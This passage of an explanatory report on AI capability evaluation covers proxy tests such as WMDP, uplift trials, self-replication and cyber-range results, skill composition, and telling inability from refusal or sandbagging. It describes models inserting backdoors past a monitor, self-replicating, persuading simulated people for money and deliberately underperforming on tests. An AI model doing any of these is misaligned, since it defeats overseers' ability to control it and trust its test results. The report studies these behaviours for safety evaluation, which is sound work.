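With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each, including logic puzzles, programming and legal questions. About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty check at the end, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run, so the search had not run out of tasks.

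But the 1,330 tasks don't each test a separate ability. The novelty check compares task descriptions, so it can treat a Sudoku and a seating puzzle as different even when they require the same reasoning. Rating each task's demands, as ADeLe does, would help show whether the task adds anything to the ability profile.

Lu and colleagues recruited people online to check the tasks and scores. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marks agreed fairly well with the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of automatically passed answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were passed, and 1 is perfect. The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with the participants on tasks they found very difficult. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to find surprising abilities, because many of those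 will appear on difficult tasks.

Even the examples in the paper need checking. In one of the surprising successes, GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views. The front view is a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top, which makes it 7 units tall, but the side view is 5 units tall, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a square pyramid and gave its height as both 3 and 5. In one of the surprising failures, it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged, which is a mistake only if the replacement is meant to ignore capitalisation.

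With so many tasks, some surprises will also be due to chance. If a subject had an 80% chance of passing each of 1,330 tasks and attempted each one three times, it would fail about 11 of them on all three attempts. An evaluator should therefore retest any surprising result with new examples of the same task.

The search's results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echolocation. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks. The results are therefore reproducible, but this also suggests that running the same scientist again would find little that it missed before. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists and using the method to supplement existing tests.

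All the models in these experiments date from 2024, and every task was a single text exchange. A better scientist could probably write better tasks, but the search would still miss abilities that only appear over weeks of work, such as many of those the yeast project requires.

The yeast evaluator could start the archive with her own four probes and keep only tasks that a program can grade. Suppose the search produces the task of identifying which of two growth curves came from a contaminated culture, and her system consistently gets it right. Once a biologist has checked the answer key, the evaluator can add the result to her map as an observation. If she also runs the task on a range of other models, she can add it to the table as a new column and start predicting how the next system will do on it.

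## Can harmless questions stand in for dangerous ones?

The yeast evaluator can eventually check her predictions by letting the system run the project. Nobody can safely do the same for a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, safer tasks that they expect to indicate the dangerous ability.

If a dangerous task requires the ability that a harmless proxy tests, a system that tries the proxy and fails can't do the dangerous task. A pass shows much less, because the dangerous task may require other abilities too. It would show that the system can do the dangerous task only if the tested ability were enough on its own.

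Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous ability. She knows that 60% of systems without the ability pass the proxy. The table shows how a result should change her estimate, depending on how often systems with the ability pass.

| Dangerous systems that pass the proxy | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 29% |
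| 85% | 9% | 26% |

In the first row, the dangerous task almost always requires the tested ability, so a fail nearly rules the danger out. In the second row, 15% of dangerous systems can do the task without that ability, so a fail is seven times less reassuring. A pass hardly changes her estimate in either row.

### Other routes to the same harm

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a proxy can support a claim of safety only if success on it is necessary for the dangerous task. The proxy would not support the claim if the system could do the task in a way the evaluators didn't foresee. In the yeast project, for example, a system that can't work out the dilutions for the growth medium could order the medium ready-mixed.

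Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to rule out other routes when the concern is human misuse, if they understand the possible routes as well as malicious users do. They see no clear way to rule them out for an AI system acting on its own, because it might succeed in a way no human would try. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some evidence that AI systems work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did.

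A system can also take a simpler route and look up the answer. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes a biology test whose questions usually require a particular research paper. Models did much better when they could search a collection of the papers. So a system that fails a closed-book test of hazardous knowledge may still be able to find and use that knowledge.

Proxies can also serve as an early warning about future systems. Evaluators test for a precursor, an ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one, such as basic programming before writing sophisticated malicious code. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this also assumes the gap between the two abilities will be long enough for someone to run the test and act on it, and nobody can currently predict how long it will be. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify such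 assumptions, and halt development when the justification is inadequate.

### From a proxy to a risk estimate

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. Its example concerns a model that might sabotage its developer's software:

1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses) the model inserts into company code each month.
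2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. Here, the model gets programming problems and tries to insert backdoors without a monitoring system noticing.
3. Elicit the model's full ability, meaning that people use prompting, tools or training to get the best performance they can from it.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy result to an upper limit on the risk metric.

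The aim is an estimate that the real figure won't exceed. For misuse, Redwood Research compares the people doing the elicitation with the likely attackers. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for, so the terrorists probably can't get anything from the model that the contractors couldn't.

That argument covers only the third step. If the contractors fail to get a good score on the wrong proxy, their failure is not a sound basis for the extrapolation in the fourth step. The proxy in the backdoor example is close to the real task, since both involve hiding backdoors from a monitor, but a multiple-choice exam is much less like making a weapon.

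### How researchers built WMDP

The best-known exam of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a public test of hazardous knowledge that wouldn't spread that knowledge. Specialists described how an AI system might help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They then wrote four-option questions about knowledge an attacker might need along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The work cost more than $200,000.

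The questions cover three kinds of topic related to the hazardous knowledge. Precursors are earlier steps, such as published research that could lead to more dangerous work. Neighbours are topics close to the most sensitive ones in the same field. Components are parts of a larger whole. For example, a cyberweapon needs a way to spread as well as a harmful payload.

A precursor or a component can be necessary for the harm, so it could be reassuring if a system fails questions about it. A neighbouring fact isn't necessary for the harm, and questions about it are informative only because a system that knows one fact in a field tends to know others. That tendency could fail for the dangerous facts.

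The paper describes 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, reports that the version in current use has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled information to make the test safe to publish. They also say that some of the biology questions cover material an unskilled person could easily find online. The filtering was sensible, but it removed the questions that would have given the most direct evidence of danger.

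Li and colleagues say a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps.

### What developers conclude from the scores

Meta ran WMDP on Code World Model (CWM), a programming model, and on three open models from 2025. It also gave them practical tests. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, much like the yeast evaluator's planted error. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and a model passed a challenge if any of its ten attempts succeeded.

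| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% | 70.5% | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% | 61.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 10 |
| CWM | 78.1% | 17.7% | 63.6% | 10 |

All four models knew most of the answers in biology but found few of the faulty steps. Part of the gap is due to the format, since guessing among four options gives 25% and BioLP-Bench is open-ended. In cybersecurity, the model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest challenges, and the model with the lowest score solved the most. The exam was therefore a poor guide to which of these models would do better in practice. The difference was only four challenges out of 40, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the knowledge is useless. None of the models fully broke into any of ten practice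 computers, even though the testers told them what kinds of weakness to look for and gave them the answer to each step they failed.

Meta also used a closer proxy for biology. Experts identified laboratory work relevant to dangerous organisms and toxins, then replaced those organisms and toxins with less harmful ones that have similar properties. For one test, they wrote 60 complete protocols for 15 substitute organisms and turned them into 400 questions, such as identifying a missing step. CWM scored 43.6%, and the other models scored between 46.0% and 51.0%. Substituting organisms preserves much more of the dangerous task than asking about a neighbouring topic, but the model still only answers questions.

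In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used the chemistry part of WMDP to test Beam, its open-weight model that anyone can download. Beam scored 62.4%, and the models Reflection tested ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection states that the test doesn't show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could apply its knowledge to a task with many steps. Meta lists among its limits the narrow coverage of its tests and its decision not to retrain the models for harmful purposes, although a skilled attacker might retrain them this way.

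Similar scores can lead to different conclusions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Because every frontier model it tested did better, it concludes that current models could lower the barriers to chemical weapons, which comes close to treating a score above the baseline as sufficient for danger. Reflection compares Beam with other models, several of which scored higher, and describes its capability on the test as limited, although Beam scored 19 points above the same expert baseline.

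Meta and Reflection both argue that releasing their models adds little risk because similar models are already available. This argument assumes that models with lower proxy scores are also less useful for causing harm, though it doesn't require knowing what score would be dangerous. Reflection's biology results show that a model's rank can depend heavily on the choice of proxy. Out of 13 models, Beam came eighth on routine molecular biology, joint third on virology, first on work with human pathogens and eleventh on a DNA design task carried out with software tools.

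A necessary condition is still useful for screening, because an evaluator can stop testing a system that fails to meet it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that plans to use WMDP's biology questions this way, before more thorough tests. It criticises the developer for not saying what score would trigger action. Ordinary models now score around 80%, so any sensible pass mark would send nearly all of them on to the thorough tests.

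### Does general ability already predict the answers?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted combination on which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on WMDP:

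| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The published figures are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that higher meant safer. Their ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so WMDP correlates more strongly with general capability than two capability benchmarks typically do with each other.

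These models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. Such a wide range of ability makes a correlation look stronger. If the relationship were a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and the models' abilities were spread only a third as widely, a correlation of 0.88 would fall to about 0.5. General ability may therefore be a less reliable guide to how this year's leading models rank on hazardous knowledge than it was for these earlier models.

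Later evidence is too thin to settle the question. In Meta's comparison, four models ranked in the same order on a test of routine molecular biology as on separate tests of virology and human pathogens. Among Reflection's 13 models, the routine test was a worse guide to pathogen scores, since Beam came eighth on the routine test and first on the pathogen test. But the pathogen test has only 100 questions, and its top five models scored within one percentage point of one another, so their order is mostly noise.

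*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates general science from narrower knowledge. Of its 3,773 knowledge questions, 3,469 cover general biology and chemistry. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy was 16.8 points lower on a narrower subset of 138 questions than on the full set, and Kimi K3's was 14.8 points lower. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific skill overstates a model's operational knowledge of hazards. This is true of the level of the scores, but general skill could still predict how models rank. If every model lost 15 points on the narrower questions, their ranking would be the same on both sets.

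Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a correlation of 0.85 between one safety measure and MMLU, the exam of academic subjects, across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. The audit covers agents' behaviour, not hazardous knowledge, so it doesn't contradict the WMDP figures. But it is a reason to distrust any new correlation based on a handful of models.

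If general ability predicts hazardous knowledge this well, testing an ordinary model's hazardous knowledge directly adds fairly little. An evaluator could instead estimate its WMDP score from published results on harmless benchmarks, much as BenchPress predicts other scores. The estimate would still be rough, because even with a correlation of 0.88, the typical error is half what it would be if the evaluator ignored general ability.

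The proxy is more useful when somebody has deliberately broken the link between general capability and dangerous knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method of unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model, that lowered WMDP scores while leaving general capabilities largely intact. General benchmarks would miss this change. They could also miss the effect of specialised training in virology, just as BenchPress could miss the effect of training in fermentation. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly for work on unlearning. Ren and colleagues consider it suitable for measuring safety progress because a developer can't improve the safety score just by making a model more capable.

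### What happened in a laboratory

A direct test of whether these scores matter is whether AI systems help people do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the laboratory workflow (the main endpoint), compared with 6.6% of those without. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

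With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI access cutting the completion rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripling it. Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on a typical individual task, where more people succeeded. They estimated that AI access made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. A fivefold increase looks unlikely for these novices and these models.

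By then, models were doing better than human experts on some written proxies. The trial is therefore evidence that a model with a high score can't necessarily turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. The model may be able to diagnose a failed step, but the novice may be unable to describe the problem to it or carry out the repair.

None of this confirms or refutes a risk from later models. The trial measured one effect for one generation of models, and forecasting the next generation would require knowing how that effect changes as models improve. Proxy scores can't show this, especially on exams where models already outscored the experts. The participants were also novices, and a model could be useless to them but valuable to a trained biologist, or the reverse.

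Reflection ran a smaller study with newer models. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They did no laboratory work. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The study can't establish this, because it had no group working without AI, and two people in ten scoring above zero is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

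Other studies have compared people writing plans with and without AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, collected the published results as uplift ratios, meaning the average performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5 for written plans, which is well above the 1.4 per laboratory task but within the trial's interval. The ratios also vary between tests of the same model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in one test and 1.5 in another that also involved written plans. Nobody can yet say whether results from written plans overstate how well people would do in the laboratory, or by how much.

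### Validating a proxy

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how well proxies work. In their example, experts describe every task with 18 numbers, covering things like its complexity, the knowledge and materials it requires, and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns two tasks' numbers into a similarity score. Researchers then run experiments on many pairs of tasks, each consisting of a proxy and a target, and measure the uplift on both. If uplift on the proxies predicts uplift on targets that weren't used to fit the prediction, the proxies are valid for tasks about that similar. A second formula estimates how likely a new proxy is to be valid from its similarity to the target:

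P(valid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁*S*)))

Here *S* is the similarity, and researchers would estimate β₀ and β₁ from the experiments. The worked example compares making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. It assumes a similarity of 0.78, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. These numbers are only illustrative. With the same β₀ and β₁, a proxy with no similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so real experiments would have to produce quite different estimates.

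The standard for validity also needs tightening. The main text suggests that the proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in uplift on new tasks, a correlation of 0.5. The appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical prediction error by 13%, and one of 0.25 reduces it by 3%. Neither comes close to showing that a system that fails the proxy must also fail the dangerous task.

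The proposal would require about 200 pairs of tasks to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from zero with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety studies. Each pair requires experiments with people on both the proxy and the target. The published studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected fill nine rows of a table, and only one of those studies released its data. They also suggest predicting uplift directly from ordinary benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks, but fitting that prediction would require many more uplift studies than exist.

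The harder problem is that nobody should run the experiments on the most dangerous targets, which is why evaluators need proxies. Vaccaro and colleagues propose starting with safe targets and extending the results to dangerous ones step by step. The yeast project could be one safe target. Researchers could give several AI systems the same written probes, let novices grow yeast with help from each system, and see whether novices did better laboratory work with the higher-scoring systems. A strong relationship would make written proxies more credible for similar laboratory tasks, but the last step from yeast to a dangerous organism would still be an extrapolation.

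## Does success on the parts predict success on the whole?

The yeast evaluator's probes each test a small piece of a three-month project. To get from the pieces to the project, she could multiply their chances of success. If the project has 32 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95^32 = 0.19

A system that succeeds at 99% of steps has a 0.72 probability of completing the whole task, so it would usually finish, while one that succeeds at 95% usually wouldn't.

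Telling these two systems apart takes a lot of probes. Suppose she tests one typical step 20 times and it passes every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, and 32 steps at that rate would all succeed less than 1% of the time. If she tests every step 20 times and sees no failures, she can be equally confident that the product of the 32 success rates is at least 86%. But that takes 640 probes, and their product is the project's chance of success only if the steps are independent.

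### Compounding errors and second attempts

Steps in a real project are seldom independent, so the whole project can be more or less likely to succeed than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests. If each of 32 steps fails 5% of the time, a run has 1.6 failures on average. All the failures might fall in the same 5% of runs, for example because the system misread the protocol on the first day, and the other 95% of runs would succeed. But if the failures were spread so that every run had at least one, no run would succeed. A 95% success rate on each step is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0% to 95% for the whole project.

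Errors can also compound. The system might label its flasks in a way that passes a check in week one but makes the records confusing by week nine. If the chance of success starts at 99% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each step, the system finishes 44% of the time, compared with 72% if the chance stays at 99%.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, one retry after each failure raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 92%, as long as the system notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the chance rises only to 43%. Kaddour and colleagues' models often approved their own failed repairs, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that her system will notice its failures. Some steps also take a long time to repeat. The system can rewrite a schedule in seconds, but replacing a ruined culture takes another four days.

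### Breaking self-replication into parts

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the component approach to self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. *RepliBench*, AISI's April 2025 summary, explains how researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out which combinations of faults would make a machine fail. The researchers started from successful replication and repeatedly asked what it would require.

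This gave them four domains: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new computers, and keeping access to those computers. They divided the domains into 20 task families containing 86 tasks in total, such as signing up for a simulated cloud-computing account. All the tests ran in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

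The full *RepliBench* paper tested five models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were used. The score is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs to succeed on only about 7% of its attempts at a single task to reach a pass@10 of 50% on that task.

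The number of attempts allowed makes a large difference when tasks form a chain. Suppose replication took four tasks, each with a pass@10 of 50%. A system would complete all four about once in 50,000 runs if it had one attempt at each task, and about once in 16 if it had ten. So pass@10 is the right measure for a system that can retry freely and recognise success, but it greatly overstates the chances of a system that somebody would shut down after its first mistake.

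AISI tested the parts because a model that can't do them probably can't replicate itself, at least if AISI divided the task correctly. This inference is useful in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes every part could do the whole task, and it lists end-to-end tests in realistic conditions as future work because real systems are complex.

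Failure on a part is stronger evidence of failure on the whole for some parts than for others. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, but the models were good at handling cryptocurrency, and some persuaded simulated people to give them money. A model might therefore obtain money without passing the check, or get a person to pass it. Models also failed sometimes because they avoided a task.

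Later models did much better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models were good at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to install copies and keep access to them.

That unevenness matters more than the average. Four stages with success rates of 95%, 95%, 40% and 10% average 60%, but their product is under 4%, compared with 13% for four stages at 60% each. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could succeed at the whole, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require the system to do several of them in sequence without anyone noticing.

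### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has tested both complete network attacks and the individual skills they involve. Its narrow tasks test particular skills, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), in self-contained set-ups. A complete attack on its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

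Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the sequence, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

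Scores on the narrow tasks were a good guide to which models would complete the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the only models that had completed the range at that point.

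Success rates on narrow tasks were a poor guide to how often the models would finish the range. If Mythos Preview had a 70% chance at each of 32 independent steps, it would finish about once in 90,000 attempts. Finishing 3 times in 10 would require about 96% per step. Most steps in the range are presumably easier than an expert-level task, and a model can retry them. The six longest narrow tasks, each of which would take a human expert eight hours or more, instead overestimated success. Mythos Preview passed all six every time and GPT-5.5 passed five, yet both often failed to finish the range.

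Average progress through the range can also mislead. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard for Opus 4.6 and each run ended at its first failure. An average of 16 steps would then imply about 95% success per step, and a third of runs would get past step 22. The chance that none of ten runs did so would be only about 2%. But *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models up to Opus 4.6, reports that the best run by any of them completed 22 steps. More likely, the runs tended to get stuck at the same few hard steps or ran out of budget. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased progress by up to 59%.

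Two models that do similarly well on narrow tasks can also get different distances through a long one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on a cyber range called The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges.

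It also warns that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Starting a fresh run at the point where the model stalled would help separate these explanations. The yeast evaluator could do this by starting her system in week nine, with the earlier records filled in. If the system passes from there but fails from the beginning, the problem is probably the length of the project.

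Failure on the whole task can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The result therefore didn't show whether it could handle the industrial equipment. The newer version of the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December 2026, AISI had a harder simulation with stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the simulation's designers hadn't deliberately built a route through it, so an evaluator had no list of steps whose success rates she could multiply. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

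The Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. When models can recover like this, multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives too pessimistic a forecast. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also describes a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so a forecast based on the intended stages would have included one they could skip. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no human defenders responded, so the results are evidence about this simulation more than about a defended company.

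### Skills that work separately and fail together

A cyber range changes many things at once, including task length, budget and the mix of skills. Experiments with small models can hold most of these fixed and change only whether the model has to combine two skills.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers taught models new skills as soft prompts, short blocks of learned numbers placed before the input while the model itself stays unchanged. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. The researchers tested each pair of skills both in a single call, where the model received both blocks and had to give the final answer, and in two calls, where it applied the second skill to the output of the first.

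Four models were tested on digit tasks and three on editing records. When a model had to use both skills in one call, its average accuracy was at most 7.6%. With two calls, it was between 88.2% and 100%. If the skills were independent, one-call accuracy would be roughly the product of the accuracies on each skill alone. On the digit tasks, it was significantly lower than that for all 27 pairs of skills in every model.

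The table gives the digit results for two of the models, including controls. The first two rows are averages and the others are medians.

| What the model combined | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Two new skills, two calls | 100% | 99.9% |
| Two new skills, one call | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| A new skill and a familiar operation, one call | 100% | 100% |
| Two skills trained side by side, one call | 98.0% | 95.3% |
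| The same, with one skill replaced by a separately trained version, one call | 12.7% | 0.5% |

The model could already perform the familiar operations, and they had appeared while it was learning the new skill. Their success shows that a soft prompt can combine with another operation in one call. But this control changed both the partner operation and its familiarity, so it can't show which change mattered.

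The replacement test is more revealing because the new version performed the same operation and scored at least 90% when tested alone. Testing each skill separately would have shown almost nothing wrong. The researchers designed both checks after seeing earlier results, so the checks need repeating.

Two calls also give the model more computation and make it write down the intermediate number, so the experiment can't separate these benefits. Written skills combined better than soft prompts in some cases. Given record-editing skills as instructions with worked examples, the largest Qwen model came within 10 percentage points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs.

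*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on nine combined tasks and found that learning from examples can cause a different problem. In one task, the model had to replace two words with their opposites and then swap them, so that "Rich Humble" became "Proud Poor". Symbols marked which operations to perform. The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and, in most tests, examples of both together.

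More examples of the combined task improved performance, but more examples of the separate operations usually reduced it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often copied the pattern in one operation's examples and performed only that operation. Examples that showed intermediate steps didn't reliably fix this, because the models could match a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues improved the results by marking where each operation belonged in the full sequence.

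These studies are proofs of principle, and their failure rates shouldn't be applied to frontier systems. The soft-prompt study used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and added each skill separately after the main training. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but on artificial symbols and short answers. Current agents write out intermediate results and check them with tools, which is closer to the two-call condition.

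To test for this problem, the yeast evaluator could ask her system to convert the units in a protocol and then, in a separate request, to build a schedule from the converted protocol. She could compare the result with what the system produces when asked to do both at once. If it fails only the joint request, she should record that the skills don't combine reliably under those conditions, even if the system has a perfect score on each.

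### When the parts put limits on the whole

A component gives an upper limit if the system can't do the whole without it, like the necessary proxies in the previous section:

P(whole) ≤ P(component)

The component test has to allow as many attempts, as much computation and as much help as the real task would. A component with a 10% success rate per attempt has a 65% success rate over ten independent attempts, so a system that can retry it ten times can succeed at the whole task at most 65% of the time. Other routes to completing the task raise this limit further. If one route depends on a component with a 10% success rate and the only other route depends on one with 15%, the limit is 25%.

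A lower limit needs a complete list of steps that would be enough for the whole task. It also needs success rates from the right conditions:

P(whole) ≥ P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying the success rates doesn't assume the steps are independent, because each rate applies to a system that has already completed the earlier steps. Retries and other routes can only raise the chance of success, so the product is a lower limit. For four steps at 90% each, that limit is about 66%. Sampling error in the rates makes the limit uncertain.

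The evaluator would need a simulation of the yeast project to measure these rates. She could save the records at the end of each successful stage and start several runs of the next stage from them. The records have to come from the system's own runs. If she writes tidy ones herself, she may remove the confusion that would have caused a later failure, and the product of the rates could be too high.

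If her list is incomplete and there are other ways to finish the project, she can't infer success or failure on the whole from results on the parts. Both conditions hold for her original four probes. The system might fail the scheduling probe but finish the project by asking the technician to draw up the schedule. It might also pass all four probes and then fail the project by using a spoiled batch in week nine.

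## Did the system fail because it cannot, because it will not, or because it is holding back?

The yeast evaluator asks her system to rebuild the incubator schedule, and it doesn't produce one. A table of passes and fails would record the same failure for any of four possible causes. The system may be unable to plan a schedule. It may have refused because it took the request for an unauthorised attempt to control laboratory equipment. It may not have had permission to open the calendar. Or it may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could.

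The possible causes of a failure lead to different predictions about the next attempt. A missing permission stops mattering once someone grants it, and a refusal may disappear if someone retrains the model. A sandbagging system could do the task once it no longer had a reason to hide the ability. Only inability is a good reason to expect the next attempt to fail too.

Suppose the system passes 60 probes out of 100, gets 10 wrong, refuses 20 and can't open the files it needs for the other 10. Its performance is 60%, but its ability could be anywhere from 60%, if it would have failed all 30 probes it didn't attempt, to 90%, if it would have passed them all. Scoring the refusals as wrong answers would lower its estimated ability, and if most of them concerned microbiology, its profile would show a gap in knowledge that might not exist.

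The evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one thing and asking again:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Make the task easier | It passes the easy versions and fails the hard ones |
| Refusal | Keep the skill but make the subject harmless | It passes |
| Missing permission | Grant the access | It passes |
| Sandbagging | Remove signs that the request is a test | It passes |

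Any of these changes could also make the probe easier by accident, so she should try each one on several probes.

### A harmless twin for each risky task

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a safety test for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs. It includes harmless comparisons so that an agent doesn't get credit for safety when it is merely incompetent. Without them, an agent that can't install any software could get credit for not installing malicious software.

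The test has 212 risky tasks, each with a harmless twin that requires the same work. In one risky task, the agent has to merge some code, but a failing check blocks the merge. In the twin, the check passes. Programs inspect the outcome directly, for example by looking in a server's records to see whether the agent leaked a fake password.

Each agent attempts every risky task four times and every twin four times. A task counts towards the safety result only if the agent completes the twin all four times:

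harm rate = eligible tasks with harm in at least one of four runs / all eligible tasks

Both parts of this rule are strict. An agent that completes a twin 95% of the time has an 81% chance of completing it four times in a row. If it causes harm in 10% of its runs on a risky task, it has a 34% chance of causing harm at least once in four runs.

Feng and colleagues tested 51 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that manages a model's tools. Claude Code, Codex and Mini-SWE-agent are harnesses. The table gives some of the results.

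| Agent | Twins completed in all four runs | Harm rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
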